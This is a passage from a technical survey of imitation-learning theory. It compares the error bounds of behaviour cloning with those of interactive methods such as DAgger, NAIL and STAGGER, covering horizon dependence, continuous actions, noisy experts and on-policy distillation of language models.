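The four-step proof does not use log loss, and Foster and colleagues acknowledge that counting mistakes gives the same rate when the candidates are deterministic and the learner fits the data exactly. They argue that log loss copes better with imperfect training. If training falls short of the best fit by ε, their bound for log loss rises by order Rε, while a learner that counts mistakes can lose RHε. But ε measures the excess log loss per episode in the first case and the excess share of wrong steps in the second. If 0.1% of steps are wrong and H = 100, the learner makes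 0.1 mistakes per episode, so the factor of H disappears when both quantities are measured per episode. The more practical advantages of log loss are that gradient methods can minimise it and that it works for experts who choose actions stochastically.

### One rule for all steps or one for each

The bound R·log|Π|/N is consistent with the tabular lower bound of |S|H²/N, which holds for every offline learner, because log|Π| can grow with H. If the expert uses one rule at all steps, a tabular problem has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so log|Π| = |S| log|A|. If each step can have its own rule, there are |A|^(|S|H) policies, and log|Π| is H times as large. With R = H, the bound is then |S|H² log|A|/N, which matches the lower bound up to the factor log|A|.

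DAgger's guarantee depends on the list in a different way. Foster and colleagues analysed a version that treats each step separately. Let Πₜ be the list of different rules that the candidate policies use at step t. The algorithm weights each rule by the product of the probabilities it gave to the expert's earlier answers at that step, and acts on the weighted average. At each step, its total log loss over N episodes exceeds that of the best rule by at most log|Πₜ|. After multiplying by the cost of a mistake, they obtain a loss of the order of

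μ · Σₜ log(|Πₜ|·H/δ) / N.

When every step has its own rule, the terms log|Πₜ| add up to log|Π|. DAgger's guarantee is then μ·log|Π|/N up to logarithmic factors, while behaviour cloning's is R·log|Π|/N. This extends the tabular gap of H/μ to any list of policies without parameter sharing. When all steps share one rule, each log|Πₜ| equals log|Π|, so the sum is H·log|Π|. DAgger's bound is then lower than behaviour cloning's only if μ is smaller than R/H. When R = H, this requires μ to be smaller than 1.

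The table gives the rates for |S| = H = 100, N = 100,000 and μ = 1, without constants, log|A| or the other logarithms in DAgger's bound.

| Expert's rule | Total reward R | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Separate for each step | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Same at every step | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Separate for each step | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Querying has a better guarantee only in the second row. In the third row, DAgger's bound is a hundred times worse because the algorithm learns each step separately, even when the steps share a rule. Foster and colleagues describe the extra factor of H in DAgger's bound as spurious, and an active learner can always fall back on behaviour cloning.

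In a tabular problem where the expert uses the same rule at every step, the earlier missing-mass calculation applies once to the whole episode instead of once to each step. The expected probability that a new episode contains an unseen state is therefore at most 4|S|/(9N). Multiplying by H gives a loss of at most (4/9)·|S|H/N, which is 0.044 in the example. When each step had its own rule, the bound for the same number of demonstrations was 2.2.

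On the road with two actions, a permanent ditch and 100 rare states, behaviour cloning lost 0.92 when each step had its own rule. With one rule for all steps, the loss is only about 0.009, even after each rare state is made 100 times rarer, which leaves about 37 of them unseen.

### Linear experts

Rajaraman and colleagues had found the same effect in 2021 for linear experts. A linear expert describes each action in each state by d numbers, called features, and chooses the action whose features have the largest weighted sum. For a driver, the features might include the distance to the kerb after the action and the change in speed. The learner knows the features but not the weights.

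Behaviour cloning's loss is at most of order dH²/N, up to logarithms, if the weights can differ at every step. If all steps share the same weights, Rajaraman and colleagues give a learner with a loss of order dH/N. With d = 10, H = 100 and N = 100,000, these rates are 1 and 0.01.

Their learner treats a whole episode as one training example. It looks for a single set of weights that maps the sequence of H states to the expert's sequence of H actions, and a sequence counts as wrong if any action is wrong. An existing algorithm for linear classification reduces the probability of a wrong sequence to about d/N, and a wrong sequence can lose at most H. This is the bad-episode argument, restricted to linear policies and a specialised algorithm. Foster and colleagues extended it to arbitrary lists of policies and to the log loss that practitioners already use.

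The result for separate weights follows from the one for shared weights. We can join the H sets of weights into a single list of dH numbers and set all the features to zero except those for the current step. The expert then has shared weights, but with dH features instead of d, so the loss of dH/N becomes dH²/N.

Rajaraman and colleagues also explain the improvement intuitively: with shared weights, every episode supplies H examples for the same classifier, so the learner has H times as much data. This is true when an episode visits many different states, but not when the car stays in the same kind of state throughout, because 100 identical steps contain no more information than one. The loss is still linear in H in that case, because a learner that doesn't know the right action repeats its mistake within a few bad episodes instead of making mistakes across many.

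### A lower bound for active learners

Foster and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove that no learner, active or offline, can always do better than H/N. The environment has two actions and two states, one common and one rare, and the learner stays in its starting state for the whole episode. The two candidate experts choose the same action in the common state and opposite actions in the rare one. The learner receives reward only in the rare state, where it gets 1 for each step on which it takes the expert's action.

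Suppose that an episode starts in the rare state with probability 1/(N + 1). With a probability of about 0.37, none of the N training episodes starts there, and the learner then has no information about which expert it is imitating. If the two experts are equally likely, it is wrong half the time in the rare state and loses H/2 per episode there. The expected loss is at least about

1/N × 0.37 × H/2 ≈ 0.18·H/N.

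The published proof uses an even rarer state and obtains a much smaller constant, 1/448. In this environment one wrong action loses exactly 1, so μ = 1. Errors don't compound, since a mistake doesn't lead to a worse state. The learner loses up to H because it lacks one fact that it needs at every step. An active learner would get this fact from a single query in the rare state, but it can't choose where an episode starts. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help either, as in the similar lower bound that Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020.

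The same construction works with more states. With one common starting state and 99 rare ones, H = 100 and N = 100,000, every learner must lose at least about 0.018 on some problem. Behaviour cloning loses at most 0.044 on every tabular problem with 100 states and the same rule at every step. Querying the expert can therefore improve the worst case by a factor of at most about 2.4, even when each mistake adds little loss. When each step had its own rule, the proved gap was at least a factor of 13.

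Foster and colleagues conclude that online imitation learning cannot improve on offline learning without further assumptions about the policy class. For every online algorithm, there is a class of two policies on which its loss is of the order of H/N, so no online algorithm can have a guarantee for all classes that beats H·log|Π|/N by more than a constant factor. The theorem still allows large gains on particular classes, as the policies with separate rules show. It also assumes realizability and counts episodes, so it doesn't determine whether an active learner could manage with fewer expert answers.

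### Exploring to identify the expert

An active learner can also benefit from querying the expert in a state the expert never visits. In another example, Foster and colleagues add one such state to the two-state problem. The expert's answer there reveals which of the two policies it follows, so a learner that deliberately goes there can reproduce the expert perfectly. It needs on the order of log(1/δ) episodes to succeed with probability 1 − δ, whatever the reward function and however large μ is.

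Offline learners still lose on the order of H/N, because no demonstration contains the revealing state. DAgger does no better, because it acts with policies that imitate the expert, and those never visit that state either. To do better, an algorithm must both query the expert and take actions the expert would never take, as the learner did when it spent one episode in the ditch to find all the exits.

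Foster and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived. The theorem fixes the environment in advance, so the algorithm can have the route to the revealing state built in. In an unfamiliar environment, a learner would first have to find such a state, and the theorem gives no bound on how long that might take.

### Four experiments on the horizon

Foster and colleagues tested in four tasks whether behaviour cloning's loss depends on the horizon H. In each task they trained an expert network or took an existing one, recorded its episodes, and trained a second network on them from random starting weights. The second network had the same architecture as the expert, which was meant to ensure realizability. They also scaled the rewards so that the expert earned at most 1 per episode on average at every horizon. With this scaling, the theory predicts that the loss won't grow with H as long as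 the policy doesn't become more complicated.

In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure must walk to the right by controlling six joints. Beamrider is an Atari shooting game with nine actions, and the network's only input is the screen. Foster and colleagues varied the horizon between 50 and 500 steps for both tasks. As episodes became longer, the loss hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider. They suggest that Beamrider benefited from the extra data in longer demonstrations, which their worst-case bound does not take into account.

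The other two tasks become harder as the horizon H grows. In Car, a vehicle moves forward one row at a time and changes lanes to avoid obstacles. A crash stops it permanently, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. The loss rose slightly with H. In Dyck, a small language model must complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order. The loss rose clearly with H, even though the network shares its parameters across steps.

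Foster and colleagues attribute the increases to the expert's policy, which needs a more complicated network for longer strings. They measured complexity roughly by multiplying the sizes of the expert's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product grew strongly with H in Dyck and only a little in Car, which matches the losses. Their explanation is plausible, but the product is only a proxy for log|Π|, and two tasks are little evidence. Dyck shows that parameter sharing alone doesn't make the loss independent of the horizon if longer tasks require a richer class of policies.

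Log loss itself made little difference in Walker2d and Car, where it could be compared with squared error. In Beamrider, squared error failed to train a useful policy even with 500 demonstrations, possibly because of numerical problems or poor settings.

All four experiments test only behaviour cloning, so they show how its performance depends on the horizon, not how it compares with DAgger. Foster and colleagues see no conflict between their results and earlier experiments in which DAgger did better. Those experiments generally didn't isolate the effect of the loss function, and DAgger may have helped for reasons unrelated to the horizon.

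### Continuous actions

This theory's success on Walker2d is surprising because the actions there are real numbers. The proof counts an episode as bad if the learner's action ever differs from the expert's, and with continuous actions it nearly always does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the expert's action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, and the function never changes faster than its input. After n exact observations, a learner can predict the action to within about 1/n, but if only an exact match counts, in the worst case it is still wrong with probability 1. The probability of a bad episode is then 1, so the bound on the loss is R, which guarantees nothing.

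Measuring the distance between the two actions avoids this problem, but errors can then compound much faster than in the discrete case. In one example, a car's offset from the centre of its lane is x, and at the next step it is either 1.05x + u or −1.05x + u, where u is the steering. The expert knows which formula applies and can return to the centre in one step. The demonstrations always stay at x = 0, so a learner can't tell from them which formula applies.

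Close to the centre, a smooth policy steers by roughly u = kx for some number k. Each step multiplies the error by 1.05 + k or by −1.05 + k, and whatever k is, one of these is at least 1.05 in absolute value. With k = 0, an initial error of 1 millimetre grows to 13 centimetres after 100 steps. With k = −1.05, the learner removes the error in one step under the first formula, but under the second the error more than doubles at every step and grows from 1 millimetre to over a metre in ten steps.

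This car drifts away if nobody steers. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems where the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially on its own. They use two systems with two-dimensional states, and doing nothing would be safe in both. But the demonstrations show the expert acting in one direction, and a smooth policy that copies those actions amplifies errors in the other direction in at least one of the two systems. If ε is the error that the best learner can reach in the expert's states, a smooth policy must lose at least on the order of 1.05ᴴ·ε on some such problem, up to a fixed ceiling. 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for H = 100 and 17,000 for H = 200, and it overtakes H² after about 220 steps.

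The result holds for every offline algorithm that outputs this simple kind of policy, including algorithms that know the reward function. For systems that are unstable without control and whose state has enough dimensions, they prove exponential growth for every offline learner, however complicated its policy.

The experts in these problems lose little reward when they take over after one wrong action, because any disturbance dies out exponentially under their control. One of the paper's lemmas, applied to the expert, bounds this loss. Suppose that a disturbance retains at most 90% of its effect at each step, that the expert's action changes no faster than the state, and that the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of state or action. Then a mistake lowers the total reward by at most 30 per unit of error in the action, whatever the horizon, so μ is at most 30 under Li and Zhang's definition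 of μ-recoverability for continuous actions.

An active learner with an average error of e in its own states therefore loses at most 30·H·e. An offline learner has no comparable guarantee, because a small error in the expert's states can grow exponentially once the learner is in control. So the gap that parameter sharing closed for discrete actions may be far wider for continuous ones. But Simchowitz and colleagues' theorems don't cover learners that query the expert, so they don't show how many episodes an active learner would need to make e small.

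Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, for example because random disturbances keep pushing the expert off course. Offline learners can also avoid it through action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. The learner then can't react wrongly to its own errors during a chunk, and in a stable system those errors fade.

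In simulations of the difficult system, ordinary behaviour cloning got worse at the task during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and executing their actions in chunks of four or eight improved them further.

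Many robot-learning systems divide each action into bins so that the network chooses from a finite list. This makes exact agreement possible again but introduces a rounding error. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyse log-loss behaviour cloning on binned actions. For a deterministic expert, they recover the familiar term H·log|Π|/N, plus a rounding term that grows polynomially rather than exponentially with H.

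Their result requires a stable system and policies that choose nearly the same action in nearby states. A binned policy can meet the second condition because its action is constant within each small region of states. Small errors within a region don't change the action, so the exponential lower bound for smooth policies doesn't apply. If the expert's action also changes slowly enough with the state, the part of the rounding term with a factor of H² disappears.

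More demonstrations can't remove the rounding error. Cao and Xie prove that offline learners trained on binned actions lose at least on the order of H·(1/N + ε) in the worst case, where ε is now the largest rounding error. Dividing a steering range of length 1 into 256 bins gives ε = 1/512, or about 0.002. With H = 100, the rounding part is about 0.2 however large N is, and it exceeds the sampling part once N exceeds 512. Doubling the number of bins halves the rounding error and, in a tabular problem, raises log|Π| by only an eighth.

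The choice of bins also matters. Some robot-learning systems learn a code for actions from the demonstrations instead of using evenly spaced bins. Cao and Xie construct a stable system in which such a code has a tiny average rounding error in the states the expert visits, but a policy that uses the code still loses an amount proportional to H. The code is accurate only for the actions the expert usually takes, and small rounding errors lead the learner to states where it needs other actions.

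They also propose a method that works without smooth policies. The learner fits a model of the environment to the demonstrations, simulates an episode from the real starting state, and carries out the simulated actions without observing any later real states. The rounding term is then proportional to H, but the sampling term shrinks only as 1/√N, and the model has to be accurate over the whole episode.

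## Random and noisy experts

So far, the expert has always taken the same action in a given state at a given step, but many experts vary their actions. A driver behind a slow lorry sometimes overtakes and sometimes waits, and a language model draws each word at random from a probability distribution. If this variation is part of the policy to be imitated, the learner has to match the expert's average reward, but if it consists of mistakes, the learner should do as well as the expert would without them.

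### Estimating probabilities instead of actions

With a random expert, one observation of a state is no longer enough. The learner has to estimate probabilities, which takes far more data.

Suppose a road forks at the first of 100 steps and the two branches never meet again. One branch earns 1 at each of the remaining 99 steps and the other earns nothing, but the learner doesn't know which branch earns the reward. The expert is one of two candidates, one that turns left with probability 0.55 and one that does so with probability 0.45. If the branch the expert takes more often earns the reward, a learner that imitates the wrong candidate loses 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. With 100 demonstrations, the learner picks the wrong candidate about 16% of the time, for an average loss of about 1.6.

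With 10,000 demonstrations, the learner can tell these two candidates apart almost perfectly. But it confuses two candidates with probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495 as often as it confused the first pair with 100 demonstrations, and its average loss is 0.16. A hundred times as much data reduces the loss on a hard problem only tenfold, so the rate is 1/√N instead of 1/N.

The loss is also proportional to the length of the branches, which makes it of order H/√N. Keeping it below a fixed amount therefore takes on the order of H² demonstrations, even with only two candidate policies. (Keeping it below a fixed share of H takes a number that doesn't depend on the horizon.)

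Querying doesn't help, because an active learner passes the fork once per episode and gets one random answer there, which is the same information it would get from one demonstration. Foster and colleagues proved a lower bound of this form with three states, two actions and two candidate policies. For every learner, active or offline, there is a problem on which it loses at least a constant times H/√N with probability at least 1/8.

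Averaging over datasets can hide this loss. Suppose the expert turns left half the time, and the learner copies the frequency it sees in 100 demonstrations. That frequency is typically off by about 0.05, which gains or loses about 5 units of reward, but the gains and losses cancel on average. Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that the average loss can fall at a 1/N rate for random experts in tabular problems. The lower bound rules out a 1/N guarantee that holds with high probability.

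### The variance of the expert's choices

Some random choices hardly affect the reward. To take this into account, Foster and colleagues measure how much the expert's expected reward depends on its own random draws:

σ² = Σₜ E[ (Vᴱₜ(sₜ) − Qᴱₜ(sₜ, aₜ))² ], with states and actions from the expert's episodes.

With probability at least 1 − δ, log-loss behaviour cloning then has a loss of at most the order of

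√(σ²·log(|Π|/δ)/N) + R·log(N)·log(|Π|/δ)/N.

The proof can't count bad episodes, as it did for deterministic experts, because even two runs of the same random expert disagree. It uses the performance difference lemma instead:

1. The learner's loss equals the expected sum of the gaps Vᴱₜ − Qᴱₜ over its own episodes. In the expert's episodes, this sum averages zero, because the expert's lucky and unlucky draws cancel, and its variance is σ².
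2. If two distributions over trajectories are a squared Hellinger distance D² apart, the average of any quantity differs between them by at most about the square root of D² times the quantity's mean square.
3. The earlier limit on D² for log-loss training then gives the first term of the bound.

The difficulty is that the sum of gaps may be much larger in the learner's episodes than in the expert's. Foster and colleagues prove that the sum rarely exceeds a multiple of R in the expert's episodes, and use this to limit the effect of extreme episodes. This step produces the second term.

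For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero and only the second term remains. In general, σ² is at most the variance of the expert's total reward, which can't exceed R². If the expert at the fork turns left half the time, its gap is 49.5 in either direction, so σ² is about 2,450, or roughly H²/4.

Let μ̃ be the signed recoverability constant, the largest absolute gap for any action. No term in σ² can exceed μ̃², so σ² ≤ μ̃²H. Suppose that at each of 100 steps the expert tosses a coin to choose between a lane that earns 1 and a lane that earns nothing, and the choice has no effect on later steps. Each gap is 0.5 in absolute value, so σ² is 100 × 0.5² = 25. Without constants and logarithms, the first term of the bound is 5/√N, compared with 49.5/√N at the fork. Doubling the horizon multiplies this term by √2 in this example and by 2 at the fork.

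If μ̃ is a constant, behaviour cloning needs on the order of H·log|Π|/ε² demonstrations to reduce the loss to ε, so the dependence on the horizon is linear again. Recoverability therefore helps the offline learner in this setting, whereas in the tabular results for deterministic experts, a small μ improved the worst case only for learners that could query the expert.

The constant μ̃ includes actions the expert never takes, so it can greatly overstate the variance. Suppose an expert chooses at random between two equally good lanes beside a ditch with no way out. Over 100 steps, μ̃ is 99 but σ² is zero, and behaviour cloning keeps its 1/N rate up to a logarithmic factor.

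Foster and colleagues left open whether the one-sided constant μ could replace μ̃. A small μ doesn't guarantee a small variance. Suppose an expert is on a road that earns nothing. At each step, it turns onto a motorway with probability 0.01, and the motorway earns 1 per step. Staying on the road for one more step reduces expected reward by less than 1, so μ is below 1. But the expert's total reward depends heavily on when it turns off, and σ² is about 1,300.

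These lower bounds are for the worst case, and querying can still help greatly with particular random experts. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, an episode has two steps. The expert's first action follows a very complicated distribution, but a simple second action can make up for any first one. An active learner such as DAgger can succeed by learning the second action, which takes only a few episodes. An offline learner that has to output a policy from the class must learn the complicated distribution, which takes a number of demonstrations proportional to log|Π|.

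### An expert that makes mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert whose randomness is unwanted. At each step, the noisy expert chooses its action from the mixture

(1 − η)·πᴱ + η·ν,

where πᴱ is the clean expert, η is the noise level and ν is a distribution over actions that may depend on the state and step. All data come from the noisy expert, but the learner's loss is measured against the clean one.

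A demonstration of 100 steps with η = 0.05 contains no corrupted step with a probability of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This matters most when one corrupted action spoils the rest of the episode. Suppose a road with a permanent ditch has a fork at its last step, and the only reward is 1 for turning the right way there. The two candidate experts agree on every action except the turn. Before the fork, every corrupted action steers into the ditch, and at the fork the noise picks each direction half the time. With η = 0.05, few demonstrations of long episodes reach the fork:

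| Horizon H | Demonstrations that reach the fork | Demonstrations needed per arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.62% | 160 |
| 200 | 0.0037% | 27,000 |
| 500 | 0.0000000008% | 130 billion |

An offline learner can only guess which way to turn until a demonstration reaches the fork, and noise in a demonstration can spoil everything after it. An active learner drives itself, so noise in the expert's answer spoils only one label. It reaches the fork in every episode because the candidates agree on the road. The noisy expert's answer there is right with probability 0.975, and after three episodes the majority answer is right with probability 0.998, whatever the horizon.

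Sriraman and colleagues state their general bounds in terms of the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the clean expert's trajectories, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the clean expert is deterministic, a distance of ε means a loss of at most the order of Rε. For offline learners that know η and ν, they prove that:

- behaviour cloning, adjusted for the known noise, reaches distance ε with on the order of (1 + ηκ)·log(|Π|/δ) / (ε(1 − η)ᴴ⁺²) demonstrations;
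- every offline learner needs at least on the order of ηκ / (ε(1 − η)ᴴ⁺¹) demonstrations on some problem with two candidate policies.

The number κ describes the noise and equals 1 when all the policies are deterministic. The formal lower bound covers only very small values of ε, but the same exponential growth occurs in the fork for a large error. The factor involving H stays modest if η is around 1/H or smaller. For example, it is about 1.1 when η = 0.001 and H = 100.

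For active learners, they propose an algorithm called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning). It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and plays episodes with the weighted mixture. It asks the noisy expert about every state it visits, then raises the weights of the policies whose noisy versions best fit the answers. NAIL needs on the order of H²·log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²) episodes, for any noise distribution. Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 therefore multiplies the number of episodes by 4, whereas the same doubling multiplies the number needed offline by about 170 at η = 0.05. The lower bound for active learners is of order ηH / (ε²(1 − η)²), so the best dependence on H is known only up to a factor of H.

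The separation does not depend on mu-recoverability, and μ appears in none of these bounds. At the fork, μ and the total reward R are both 1, so the earlier guarantee for DAgger would be no better than the one for behaviour cloning. Nobody can drive out of the ditch, but the active learner still does better because it needs the expert's answers only on the road.

### When noise hides small differences

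The number κ comes from a condition called domination. The noise is κ-dominated if, for every action that the clean expert or the candidate policy ever takes, the action's probability under the noise is at most κ times the sum of its probabilities under the expert and the policy. If the expert and the policy are both deterministic, κ = 1 always works, because the sum is then at least 1.

The condition matters when policies differ in rare actions. Suppose one candidate never takes a certain turning and another takes it 1% of the time. Without noise, seeing the turning taken once is enough to identify the second candidate, and about 100 observations of that candidate usually include it. Now let η be 0.2, with noisy actions that are the turning half the time. The two candidates appear to take it 10% and 10.8% of the time, and telling them apart takes several thousand observations. In this example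 κ is 50. Querying the expert doesn't remove this difficulty, because the answers contain the same noise.

If κ is small, an active learner can avoid any explicit dependence on the horizon. Sriraman and colleagues' elimination algorithm plays each candidate policy in turn and discards it if another candidate fits the expert's answers much better. But the number of episodes it needs grows with |Π| instead of log|Π|, which makes it unusable for neural networks. They left open whether a learner can avoid both this growth and the explicit dependence on the horizon.

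### Unknown noise

A learner that doesn't know η and ν may be unable to identify the clean expert, however much data it has. Suppose the noisy expert turns left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. The clean expert might always turn left, in which case the right turns are mistakes, or it might turn right 20% of the time on purpose.

Sriraman and colleagues therefore assume a deterministic clean expert, a noise level of at most α, and noise that gives no single action a probability above ρ. They also require α(1 + ρ) < 1, which guarantees that the expert's answer is more likely to be the right action than any particular wrong one. Their algorithm for this case, NAILGUN, gives each policy a weight and multiplies it by a fixed factor each time the policy agrees with one of the expert's answers. It always plays the action whose supporting policies have the most total weight.

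Whenever NAILGUN takes a wrong action, at least half the weight belongs to policies that disagree with the clean expert somewhere in that episode. The expert's answers then reduce the weight of those policies relative to the clean expert's policy, by a constant factor on average. This can't happen often before the clean expert's policy dominates. With α = 0.2, ρ = 1/7 and a million candidate policies, the proof shows that NAILGUN takes wrong actions in at most about 53 episodes on average during training, however long the episodes are. This guarantee is better than NAIL's, even though the noise is unknown, because it relies on the clean expert being deterministic.

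### On-policy distillation

The theory applies directly to training language models. Distillation usually trains a student model on answers recorded from its teacher, which is behaviour cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each position, as in the active setting.

Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student, which is the average log ratio of their probabilities. Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices and penalises the student for giving them low probability. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices and penalises the student for choices to which the teacher gives low probability.

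Standard on-policy distillation samples the student's text from the student's own probabilities. In the experiments, NAIL instead picks the student's most probable token at every position, so the text has no random slips, but it still compares the full probabilities of teacher and student there. Suppose the student gives the right token a probability of 0.95 at each of 31 steps. Random sampling gets all 31 right in only about 20% of attempts, while picking the most probable token gets them all right every time.

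Sriraman and colleagues first tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7). A small transformer had to write down each running total. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit with probability 0.2, and after the first wrong total it wrote only random digits. About 8,800 of its 3 million demonstrations (about 0.29%) contained no wrong total. Both the forward and reverse versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning and both versions of standard on-policy distillation failed to learn the task.

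With a clean teacher, behaviour cloning learned fastest. But the comparison disadvantaged the active methods, because the teacher's feedback still became random once the student wrote a wrong total.

The second test used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The teacher was the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version. Before training, the student solved 9.09% of the problems. Raising the teacher's temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, made it noisier. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4, where it often wrote meaningless symbols.

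With the temperature-1 teacher, every form of on-policy distillation did much better than behaviour cloning, and the forward-KL versions reached about 40%. This gain may be due more to the student's size than to noise. With the temperature-4 teacher, behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation left the student at 0%, worse than before training. Sriraman and colleagues write in the main text that only the reverse-KL version of NAIL still worked, but they report in an appendix that both versions rose above 9.09%.

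The experiments support the choice of greedy text more than they test the theorems, because they use ordinary gradient training instead of NAIL's weights and omit the theory's noise correction to the student's probabilities.

### How realistic the noise model is

The exponential bound requires mistakes that ruin the rest of a demonstration. A human driver who drifts towards the verge usually steers back, so the recording remains useful and even shows how to recover. The addition experiments hint at this, since with some combinations of length and noise, behaviour cloning learned better from slightly noisy demonstrations than from clean ones. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the noise exposed it to unfamiliar states. Their rule makes everything after a mistake random, which they call pessimistic, and language models do sometimes correct their own errors.

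The worst case also depends on information that appears only late in an episode. If the same kind of fork came up within the first few steps, most demonstrations would reach it before any noise occurred, and a learner that shares parameters across steps could apply what it learned there to later steps.

Noise from temperature is an especially weak reason to query, because a developer who controls the teacher can turn the temperature down. Raising the temperature also doesn't change how the teacher ranks tokens, so the best token remains the most probable even when the teacher's complete answers are nonsense. Mistakes that the teacher has learned are harder to remove, but they probably don't follow the model either. A teacher may repeat the same mistake on a certain kind of problem, and then asking again gives the same wrong answer.

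The model may also be too favourable to active learners, since it assumes the same noise level η for the expert's answers in every state. A teacher may be less reliable when continuing a weak student's muddled text than when continuing its own. The failure of standard on-policy distillation in the addition task shows how much this can matter.

The advantage of querying also depends on judging the student against a clean expert. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, instead measure how closely the student matches the teacher itself, using reverse KL over whole trajectories. They find that if the teacher reveals its full probability distribution at every position, the best rate is the same whether the student or the teacher writes the training text. Their result assumes a limit on how strongly a student can favour text that the teacher would rarely write.

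If the student sees only the teacher's probability for the token that was written, student-written text can be worse to learn from than teacher-written text. Suppose the teacher gives most of its probability to one token out of 1,000. A single token written by the teacher will probably be that one, while a student that proposes tokens at random may need hundreds of attempts to find it. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed can grow almost in proportion to the number of possible actions in such cases.

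## Counting the cost by label instead of by trajectory

The comparisons between active and offline learners so far have counted episodes. An episode in which the expert answers one question counts the same as one in which it answers a thousand, so a learner gains nothing by asking fewer questions per episode. Li and Zhang's *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* instead assigns a cost of 1 to each recorded state-action pair and a cost of C to each answer. For a deterministic expert whose policy is on the learner's list, they prove that querying can have a better guarantee than behaviour cloning under this measure, even when all steps share the same parameters.

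### One question per episode

Their algorithm STAGGER, short for State-wise DAgger, asks a single question in each episode. When all the candidate policies are deterministic, it works as follows:

1. Give every policy on the list the same weight.
2. Play an episode. At each step, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and take its action.
3. Pick one of the H steps at random and ask what the expert would do in that state.
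4. Set the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer to zero, and return to step 2.

After N questions, STAGGER outputs an equal mixture of the N policies it has played.

The proof limits the total number of mistakes during training. Let q be the share of the remaining weight that agrees with the expert in the queried state. The learner takes a wrong action there with probability 1 − q, and the expert's answer multiplies the remaining weight by q. The expert's own policy always keeps its initial weight of 1/|Π|, so the total can't fall below that. The product of all the q's is therefore at least 1/|Π|, so the sum of log(1/q) over all the questions is at most log|Π|. Since 1 − q is never larger than log(1/q), the expected number of mistakes in queried states is at most log|Π|, however many questions the learner asks.

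Each queried state is a random draw from the learner's own episode, so 1 − q is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's error rate in its own states. Averaged over the N rounds, this error rate is at most log|Π|/N. Inserting it into the bound μ·H·e gives

expected loss ≤ μH·log|Π|/N, where N is the number of labels.

Li and Zhang prove a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, which adds 2·log(1/δ) to log|Π|.

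### Why labelling whole episodes wastes answers

DAgger queries the expert at every step but doesn't update its policy until the episode ends. If the car spends 1,000 steps in a kind of state where the policy is wrong, the expert corrects the same mistake 1,000 times. STAGGER gets one correction and updates its policy before it queries the expert again. In online learning this is a problem of delayed feedback, and Li and Zhang attribute an extra factor of H in the number of labels to it.

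They also analyse TRAGGER, a variant of DAgger that asks about every state but draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Its loss after N episodes is at most 2R·(log|Π| + 2·log(1/δ))/N, whatever μ is. An active learner can therefore match behaviour cloning's rate per episode up to a constant, without the extra factor of H in Foster and colleagues' bound for DAgger. However, TRAGGER's guarantee per label is still much weaker than STAGGER's.

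Suppose that H = R = 1,000, μ = 10 and log|Π| = 20, which corresponds to a list of about 485 million policies. With C = 1 and a budget of one million, the bounds are as follows, leaving out the terms that contain δ:

| Learner | What the budget buys | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,000 demonstrations | 20 |
| DAgger, learning each step separately | 1,000 fully labelled episodes | 200 |
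| TRAGGER | 1,000 fully labelled episodes | 40 |
| STAGGER | 1,000,000 episodes with one label each | 0.2 |

The two bounds for DAgger and STAGGER differ by exactly the factor H.

### When an answer is worth its price

If answers cost more than recorded actions, the same money buys more demonstrations. N questions cost as much as CN recorded actions, or CN/H demonstrations, with which behaviour cloning's bound is

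R·log|Π| / (CN/H) = RH·log|Π|/(CN).

STAGGER's bound is lower if C < R/μ, which is 100 in the example. At C = 5, a million answers cost as much as 5,000 demonstrations. With that many demonstrations, behaviour cloning's bound falls from 20 to 4, still twenty times STAGGER's 0.2. Li and Zhang require C to be well below R/μ, because the comparison ignores constants.

The threshold R/μ is the number of worst-case mistakes that would lose the whole reward of an episode. On a road with a permanent ditch, the threshold is close to 1, so the guarantee favours asking the expert only if an answer costs about as little as a recorded action.

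C depends on whether the expert is a program or a person. A program can label an isolated state about as easily as it can act in one. A person demonstrating a task knows what has just happened, whereas STAGGER would show them a single moment from the middle of one of the learner's episodes. It's hard to choose a steering angle from a still picture without feeling how fast the car is turning, and Li and Zhang mention that people who label after the event can be inconsistent. Inconsistent labels also violate the assumption of a deterministic expert.

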